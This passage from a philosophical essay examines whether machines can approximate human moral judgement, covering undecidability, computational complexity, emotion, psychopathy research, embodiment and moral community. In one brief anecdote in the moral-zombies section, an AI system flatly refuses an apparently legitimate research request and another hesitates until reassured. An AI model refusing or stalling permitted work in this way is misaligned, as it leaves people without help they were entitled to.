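The fourth step misapplies the halting problem, which rules out a single checker that works for every program. We can still prove that some particular programs stop. A program without loops always stops, and so does one that repeats a step exactly a thousand times. A neural network of the usual kind performs a fixed number of operations on each input, and developers limit how many tokens a language model can produce. Passamonti emphasises that nobody can understand what such a machine has learned. That makes its decisions hard to predict, but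 we can still know that it will finish.

The drone might always reach a decision even if nobody could prove that it does. So the fifth step follows from the fourth only if we add the premise that a moral agent must be provably guaranteed to reach a decision.

A designer can also provide the guarantee by adding a timer that aborts the mission if the drone has not reached a decision after two seconds. Passamonti might object that a timer is not a moral decision, but people adopt similar policies for good moral reasons. The woman with the key, for example, might resolve to stop if she is still undecided when she reaches the cyclist. The drone is dangerous because its designers made striking the default.

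The argument also depends on people being exempt from the limit. Passamonti writes that a human operator "would always decide", but offers no evidence for this, and people do sometimes hesitate until it is too late. If human thought follows an algorithm, the halting problem applies to it too, and no checker could guarantee that every possible operator would decide. The claim that human thought doesn't follow an algorithm is a large one and needs its own defence. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that nothing in known physics can compute more than a Turing machine can, which would include brains.

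A better argument would apply undecidability to the second step. Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can tell, for every formula in first-order logic, whether it is valid. First-order logic is the ordinary logic of predicates with "all" and "some". A machine whose commitments can be any formulas in this logic therefore can't always tell whether a new action is consistent with them. But nobody has shown that people can do this either, and the drone has only three commitments and two options. If its designers use a simpler logic, without "all" and "some", a program can always check whether an action is consistent with the commitments, though perhaps slowly.

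### Checking a program is harder than running it

The halting problem limits what we can know about machines in advance. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) illustrates this with a story about a railway. An engineer with a criminal past, who claims to have reformed, delivers software to control a set of points, along with its complete code. A robot guard must detain her until it knows whether the software could ever send a train down a track where people are working. The guard should release her if the software is safe and keep her in custody if it isn't. The code determines which is right, but no algorithm can find the answer for every program.

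This remains true even if the engineer promises that her software always responds quickly. Suppose the software receives a string of *n* signals and runs the first *n* steps of some program B. If B has stopped by then, the software sends the train towards the workers, and otherwise it sends the train the safe way. The software always finishes in a time roughly proportional to *n*. But some string of signals will send the train towards the workers if and only if B eventually stops, so a guard that could always detect this danger could solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

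Fox warns against concluding this too quickly, because Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on inputs and outputs, and being moral may also depend on how a machine reaches its output. In Fox's example, a driverless bus carrying 20 schoolchildren has less than a second to choose between going over a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. A program that would choose well but takes longer than that is no use. If speed is part of being moral, Rice's theorem doesn't apply, and Fox considers it an open question whether a general test could exist.

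Fox is right about the theorem, but the railway software suggests that a speed requirement won't help much. If the time limit can grow with the length of the input, software of that kind meets it, and there is still no test that can always determine whether the software is safe. If the limit is a fixed number of steps, a program can read only a limited amount of input before it answers, so the possible cases are finite and a tester could in principle try them all.

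The same is true of a language model that accepts texts only up to some maximum length. But there are far too many texts, even short ones, for anyone to test a model on all of them. So the number of cases, rather than the halting problem, prevents people from checking real machines completely.

All these results concern verification, and they don't prevent a program from judging well. A doctor can treat her patients well even though we can't test her on every future one. The robot guard's judgement fails in some cases only because its moral question is about what another program will do. Even there, Englert and colleagues define the right choice by the facts about the code, regardless of what the guard can find out. A guard that searched the code thoroughly, found nothing wrong and released the engineer would have acted reasonably, even if a fault came to light later. Englert and colleagues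 deliberately make no claim about how well a human guard would do.

They recommend that manufacturers supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. Checking a finished proof is routine, even when finding one is not. This works well for a specification such as "never send a train down a closed track", but nobody has written a comparable one for giving reasonable moral verdicts.

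### A billion ways to help a cyclist

Computational complexity is the study of how much time and memory a solvable problem takes, and in particular how quickly these requirements grow with the size of the input.

Suppose the woman with the key has 30 yes-or-no choices. She could ring her friend, give the cyclist her coat, move the bicycle, ask a boy to take the key, ask the boy to wait at the corner for the ambulance, and so on. If the value of each choice didn't depend on the others, she could make 30 separate judgements. But the choices interact. Both errands for the boy are good ideas, and he can't do both. To be sure of finding the best plan, she may have to compare every combination, and there are

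2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824

of them. At one a second, this would take 34 years.

A computer that compared a billion plans a second would need about one second to compare every possible plan involving 30 yes-or-no choices. With 60 choices it would need about 37 years, and with 90 choices about 39 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed. Faster hardware helps little, because doubling the speed allows only one more choice in the same time.

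Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, analyses several tasks of this kind. He begins by assuming that an oracle tells the machine how good the outcome of any plan would be:

| Task, with *n* possible acts | How the work grows |
|---|---|
| Find the best single act | In proportion to *n* |
| Find the best plan of one or two acts | In proportion to *n*² |
| Find the best combination of any number of acts | In proportion to 2ⁿ |
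| Find the best sequence, when order matters | In proportion to *n*! (1 × 2 × … × *n*) |

Four acts form 15 combinations but 64 sequences. Ten acts form 1,023 combinations and more than 9.8 million sequences.

### Which theories cost the most?

Without the oracle, a consequentialist machine must also predict outcomes. To work out expected utility, it needs probabilities, which are often calculated with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make others more or less likely. The calculation is quick when the events form a simple chain, but it is NP-hard for networks in general. No known method for NP-hard problems keeps computing time from growing explosively in the worst cases, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Even approximating the probabilities is NP-hard in general.

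Moral problems become even harder to compute when the world keeps changing. Stenseke describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any unwatched child may be getting into mischief. In the general version of this problem, no efficient method can guarantee even a roughly optimal division of the babysitters' attention. If a machine sees only part of its surroundings and must plan for an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable. A strict consequentialist who counts every consequence for ever may therefore have a standard that no algorithm can always apply.

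Deontology seems to require much less computation. Stenseke cites a 2020 study by Lindner and colleagues that compared how hard it is to tell whether a plan is permissible under different moral principles. Under a simple deontological principle, the time grows in proportion to the size of the problem, because the program checks each act against a list. Under utilitarianism, the task belongs to a class that computer scientists think is even harder than the NP problems.

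But following rules takes little computation only if somebody has already labelled the acts. To follow "do not harm others", a machine must recognise which of its acts would harm someone, which again requires it to predict their effects. A Kantian or contractualist machine may also have to work out which rules everyone could accept. This can be modelled as a search for a stable set of strategies that gives people the greatest total benefit, which is also NP-hard. Reasoning in richer logics of obligation often takes a lot of computation too. Stenseke mentions one in which reasoning is efficient, but it can express only fairly simple statements.

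For virtue ethics, Stenseke concentrates on learning from examples. One result from learning theory gives a number of examples that is enough:

*N* = (1/ε) · ln(|H|/δ)

Here |H| is the number of rules the learner considers, ε is the highest error rate allowed, and δ is the chance that the learner exceeds it. The formula assumes that one of the rules is correct.

Suppose each case has ten yes-or-no features, and we want to be 95 per cent sure of a rule that is right 95 per cent of the time. If the learner considers only the 3¹⁰ rules that require, forbid or ignore each feature, 280 examples are enough. If any rule is possible, the formula requires more than 14,000 examples, although only 1,024 different cases exist, so the learner is more or less memorising the answers. Holism about reasons makes this worse, because a learner needs more examples when features can combine in more ways, unless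 it can assume some pattern in the combinations. The formula also leaves out the time it takes to find a rule that fits the examples, which can be enormous.

### What do shortcuts buy?

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, which follows if "perfect" means always finding the best option. Few people would demand that, and he acknowledges that an act can be permissible without being the best. He uses exact solutions as his standard partly because they are easier to compare. His results mostly describe the worst cases. A problem that is impractical to solve in general may be easy when there are only four choices or when the events form a chain.

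The woman could consider only plans with one or two acts. That leaves 465 plans, which she could compare in under eight minutes at one a second, but she would miss any good plan that needs three acts. She could also stop at the first plan that seems good enough.

Some approximation methods guarantee a minimum quality, for instance a result at least half as good as the best possible. Whether half is acceptable is a moral question. It may be fine for dividing up an afternoon's errands, but not if it means rescuing five people when ten could have been saved. A rule of thumb such as "stop for anyone who is hurt, unless help is already there" has no guarantee, but it takes almost no time to apply.

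People face the same computational limits. The brain does a great deal of work in parallel, but 2⁹⁰ plans are still too many for it to evaluate. Some evidence also suggests that people take shortcuts. Stenseke cites experiments in which an extra mental task slowed people's utilitarian judgements but not their other moral judgements. In another study, which fitted a model to results from many strategic games, people followed chains of "she thinks that I think" for only about 1.5 steps on average. These findings are what we would expect if people used rules because calculation takes so much work, but they don't prove it.

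Computational complexity is therefore a poor reason to think that machines can't approximate human moral reasoning. It would show that machines must fall short only if people solved the problems that require so much computation, and they almost certainly don't. A machine could use the same shortcuts people use, though it would also need the knowledge that makes those shortcuts work.

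## Does moral judgement require feeling, a body or membership in a community?

Even if a machine had all the knowledge and shortcuts it needed, and its verdicts on the woman with the key and everyone else were faultless, some philosophers would still object. They might say that it isn't really judging, because it feels nothing or doesn't act on reasons, or that it has no standing to judge, because nobody can hold it responsible. Neither objection implies that the machine's verdicts would be wrong, so neither limits how closely they can approximate people's. But philosophers often add that a machine without feelings, a body or a place in human life would get some cases wrong. Such errors would limit the approximation, and researchers can test whether they occur.

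### Judging without normal emotions

Sentimentalism is the view that moral judgement consists in emotion or depends on it. David Hume held that we feel the difference between right and wrong rather than discovering it by reason. On one modern version, a person who judges an act wrong has an emotion such as anger or guilt about it, or is at least disposed to have one. On another, called neo-sentimentalism, she judges that such an emotion would be appropriate, which she can do while feeling calm.

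If the first version is correct, a machine without emotions makes no moral judgements. Whether its verdicts would differ from ours is a separate question, and the best evidence on it comes from people whose emotions are unusual.

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, helps to process emotion. A 2018 review, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, reports that people with damage to this region usually respond normally to moral dilemmas, except in cases like the footbridge, where they would have to cause serious bodily harm themselves to save several people. In those cases they accept the harm more often than other people do, decide faster, and show weaker skin responses (a measure of emotional arousal). In healthy people, stronger skin responses go with less willingness to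 endorse the harm. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* concludes from such findings that emotions seem to cause at least some moral judgements.

A utilitarian might think these patients judge the footbridge case better than the rest of us do. But they also tend to judge acts by their outcomes and neglect intentions, which looks more like a mistake. They might see little wrong with a driver who tried to run the cyclist over and missed.

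Dulled emotion doesn't explain everything about these patients. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The patients refused unfair offers more often than other people, as if they were angrier about them. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that this is hard to reconcile with a simple loss of emotion, though the game involved real money and the dilemmas were hypothetical. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite pattern on moral dilemmas in people with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory. They rejected harmful acts more often than other people and had stronger skin responses.

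The age at which the damage occurs also matters. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, damage to this part of the frontal lobes before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. Emotion may therefore matter more for learning morality than for applying it later. Someone injured at 40 has already learned from decades of ordinary feeling. A language model has had no feelings to learn from, but it learns from text written by people who had them.

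### What psychopathy shows

People with psychopathic traits tend to lack empathy and guilt, so if moral judgement depends on these emotions, they should be bad at it. Early evidence seemed to support this. Children as young as three can tell moral rules from conventional ones. They say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it. According to *Psychopaths and blame*, the psychologist James Blair found that psychopaths in a small sample did not make this distinction reliably. They tended to say that none of the acts they were asked about was acceptable, even if an authority allowed it.

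A lack of empathy might explain this, but so might a wish to make a good impression. When researchers later gave 109 prisoners a version of the task that made strategic answers harder, overall psychopathy scores did not predict performance.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined the results of 23 studies, which had 4,376 participants in total. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers to sacrificial dilemmas and at 0.10 with unusual moral reasoning. Squaring these figures suggests that it accounts for about 2.6 per cent of the variation in answers and 1 per cent of the variation in reasoning. Results vary between individual studies. One found that students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice one person for several. In another, psychopathic offenders judged much as other people did,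 and the researchers concluded that these offenders know right from wrong but don't care.

Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers measure. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that different components of psychopathy predicted opposite decisions, so their effects could cancel out in a total score. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found that psychopathic traits were linked to what people said they would do but not to what they judged acceptable. Standard dilemmas may also miss some of psychopathy's effects. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* asked about emotional distress separately from physical harm, and found that psychopathy did affect some judgements.

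None of these people lacked feeling altogether, so the studies can't show what judgement would be like without any. They suggest that emotion affects some human verdicts, and a machine that matched people would have to reproduce those effects somehow. But they give little support to the claim that people need normal moral emotions to reach ordinary verdicts. A sentimentalist can reply that a psychopath who calls theft wrong is only reporting what other people think. That may be true, but it is a point about what counts as a judgement, which better data on verdicts wouldn't settle.

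### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that good behaviour could never make a machine a moral agent. She imagines creatures that act exactly as people do, giving to charity or betraying their friends, but feel nothing. Her argument against counting them or algorithms as moral agents has roughly five steps:

1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons and is answerable to others.
2. To act for a moral reason, one must value something.
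3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value anything.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

In one of Véliz's examples, a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. She says the person's struggle is only an instruction for the robot, because the robot has no desires and no idea how aching arms feel. She thinks a moral agent must have felt some pain, though not every kind.

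Parts of Véliz's case rely on older kinds of software. She writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only programme it, but people now often give language models reasons. Lazar recalls asking two AI systems to help him find people who had sought advice about getting around unjust or absurd rules. OpenAI's Codex simply refused, while Claude explained its reluctance and was reassured when he addressed its concerns. Véliz could answer that Claude responded to his words without caring about anything, but the words still changed its response.

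Véliz also thinks that no agent without sentience, the capacity to feel, will be able to identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them. She argues that programmers can give a machine only proxies for moral reasons, such as "don't make people cry", a rule that fails when a child needs a vaccination. Like other arguments from exceptions, this counts against hand-written rules more than against language models, which already identify many of the ethical problems in written cases. If these models feel nothing, their ability to do this is evidence against her claim, though their mistakes make it debatable whether they respond adequately.

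### Understanding pain from the outside

The fullest reply to Véliz is functionalist, meaning that it defines mental states by what they do rather than how they feel. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines a robot with every useful capacity except conscious experience and asks whether it would have to lack anything that moral agency requires. Semler considers four requirements: intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.

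The concept of pain is the hardest test. A robot that has never felt pain doesn't know what pain is like, but it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler argues that this knowledge is enough for the robot to know what it owes others. People also rely on such knowledge to understand why hurting an octopus is wrong, since they can't imagine how the octopus feels.

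The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno, a neo-sentimentalist, compares a machine without emotions to a blind person whose device identifies the colour of whatever she touches. She could draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw, but she couldn't grasp why some colours seem calming. He thinks that a being without moral emotions similarly can't fully grasp "wrong". Semler replies that the blind person still has the concept of red, and can learn which colours calm people and why.

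Moral understanding also involves abilities beyond sorting acts correctly. Semler borrows a list of them from the philosopher Alison Hills, including explaining in one's own words why an act is wrong and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but different case. The woman with the key might explain that she may walk on because help is coming, and then see that this no longer holds if the ambulance has broken down. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling.

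But all of Semler's human examples are people who have felt something, and Véliz's point was that some experience is necessary. Semler admits that the possibility of understanding without any consciousness is partly speculative, and asks those who disagree to explain what feeling adds. One answer is that a being that has never felt anything has to take it on trust that pain is bad. That seems a real difference in understanding, but it needn't lead to different verdicts if the machine has learned from beings who know this from experience.

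Lazar asks whether a competent machine without feelings would be a counterexample to sentimentalism. He also raises the opposite possibility, that a model's moral judgements depend on circuits that function like emotions. That would support sentimentalism, at least as an account of how judgement works.

### Expertise without rules

Véliz describes morality as more like knowing how to do something than knowing that something is true. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, had developed a detailed version of this idea by the early 1990s. In their account, people acquire a skill in five stages:

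- A novice follows rules about features that anyone can recognise.
- An advanced beginner also notices things that the rules don't mention.
- A competent performer chooses a plan and cares whether it succeeds.
- A proficient performer sees at once what matters, but still has to work out what to do.
- An expert usually sees what to do as well.

A child might begin with "never lie", learn some exceptions, and eventually know when to tell the truth without consulting a rule. The brothers thought that moral philosophers had concentrated on principles and hard choices, and so had mistaken an earlier stage of moral learning for the highest one.

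Their evidence came largely from other skills. In one experiment, the chess master Julio Kaplan played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, which suggests that an expert can choose well without deliberating step by step. However, it is harder to tell a moral expert from someone who is merely confident, because no result shows whether the woman was right to walk on, as the result of a game shows who won.

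The account is a strong objection to building a moral machine by asking experts for their rules, since experts may not be using any. It is a weaker objection to a trained network, which doesn't consult stated rules either. In "Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain" (1988), the Dreyfuses were more hopeful about networks than about explicit rules, but doubted that networks would generalise as people do. They thought a network might have to share our needs and emotions, and have a body that moves and gets hurt like ours, to find the same things similar as we do.

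Language models are evidence against the strong claim that accurate moral judgement requires a body, because they have none and yet handle many new written cases much as people would. It is still plausible that a body helps with details people rarely write about. People have written a great deal about promises and injuries, but much less about how a man holds his shin when he is really hurt. Models' poor results on videos of everyday situations fit this weaker claim, although the models may need better visual training rather than a body. Learning by doing also provides different feedback. Someone who arrives late to meet a friend sees her standing in the rain, whereas the people who rate a model's answer usually see only the text.

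### The right act for the wrong reason

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that an autonomous weapon is objectionable however well it chooses its targets, because it can't act for moral reasons. They compare it to two soldiers who kill only legitimate targets. One is a sociopath who is unmoved by any moral reason for or against killing, and the other fights because he hates the targets' ethnic group. Most people would be uneasy about sending either man to war, and Purves and colleagues object to the weapon for a similar reason. They accept that other considerations could outweigh this objection, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

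Semler disputes the claim that machines can't act for moral reasons, arguing that a robot does act for a moral reason if it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right and therefore helps. This reply works only if a robot can have beliefs and desires without consciousness. Many philosophers define beliefs and desires by their role in producing action, which makes this possible, but others would say that the robot only behaves as if it had them.

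Reasons also matter for predicting behaviour. Suppose the woman stops for the cyclist only because her employer is watching. The cyclist gets the same help, but the woman may walk past next time if her employer isn't there. The facsimile problem raises a similar worry about machines. Experiments that change one fact at a time can show whether a machine's verdict depends on the injury, but not that the injury matters to the machine, which is what Purves and colleagues think is missing. If the verdicts stay correct across enough new cases, the remaining objection is about the moral worth of the act.

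### Taking part in an argument

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane is more concerned with what automation does to communities. In "The Impossibility of Automating Ambiguity" (2021), she argues that people and their relationships are always unfinished, and that people work out what things mean by dealing with one another. Machine-learning systems sort people and situations into categories drawn from past data, and institutions that act on the results can settle questions that were still open. For example, a hiring program that learns from past appointments affects who gets the chance to show that the old pattern was wrong.

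In the town where 60 per cent think that the woman must stop, suppose, for example, that everyone asks the same assistant, which always gives the majority's verdict. Over the years the minority might shrink without anyone persuading them, and the developers would train the next version on the new consensus. The assistant would match the town's views better each year, partly because it had changed them, so a high accuracy score would not reassure someone who shares Birhane's concern.

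A designer could respond by having the assistant present both views, ask questions and keep learning as opinions change. Law books and advice columns also fix answers to some extent, though they don't advise a whole town in private, as an assistant could. Birhane's objection is therefore stronger against programs that make decisions about people than against those that help someone think. A model that nobody updates will eventually misrepresent a community whose views have changed, but the objection doesn't show that a machine would misjudge a case today.

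Members of a moral community also answer to one another. If the woman is late, her friend can complain and she can apologise. Véliz argues that blaming or punishing an algorithm makes no sense, because locking up a robot doesn't punish it if it doesn't value freedom. She also worries that blaming machines would let the people who design and use them escape responsibility. That worry is a good practical reason not to blame machines, but it doesn't prove that no machine could be responsible.

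The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* recommends building military robots to interpret human blame and respond to it, because they will sometimes make mistakes. But if a robot behaves better after a reprimand, that gives us a reason to correct it and doesn't show that it deserves blame. Semler goes further and thinks a being without consciousness could be responsible if it knew it had done wrong, could explain why and offered compensation.

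*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests calling current systems "agentic tools". An agentic tool pursues goals with some independence, but people set its objectives and limits, and the term doesn't imply that the system is morally responsible. If an assistant wrongly tells the woman that an ambulance is coming and she walks on, the cyclist can demand an explanation from her and from the company that supplied the assistant.
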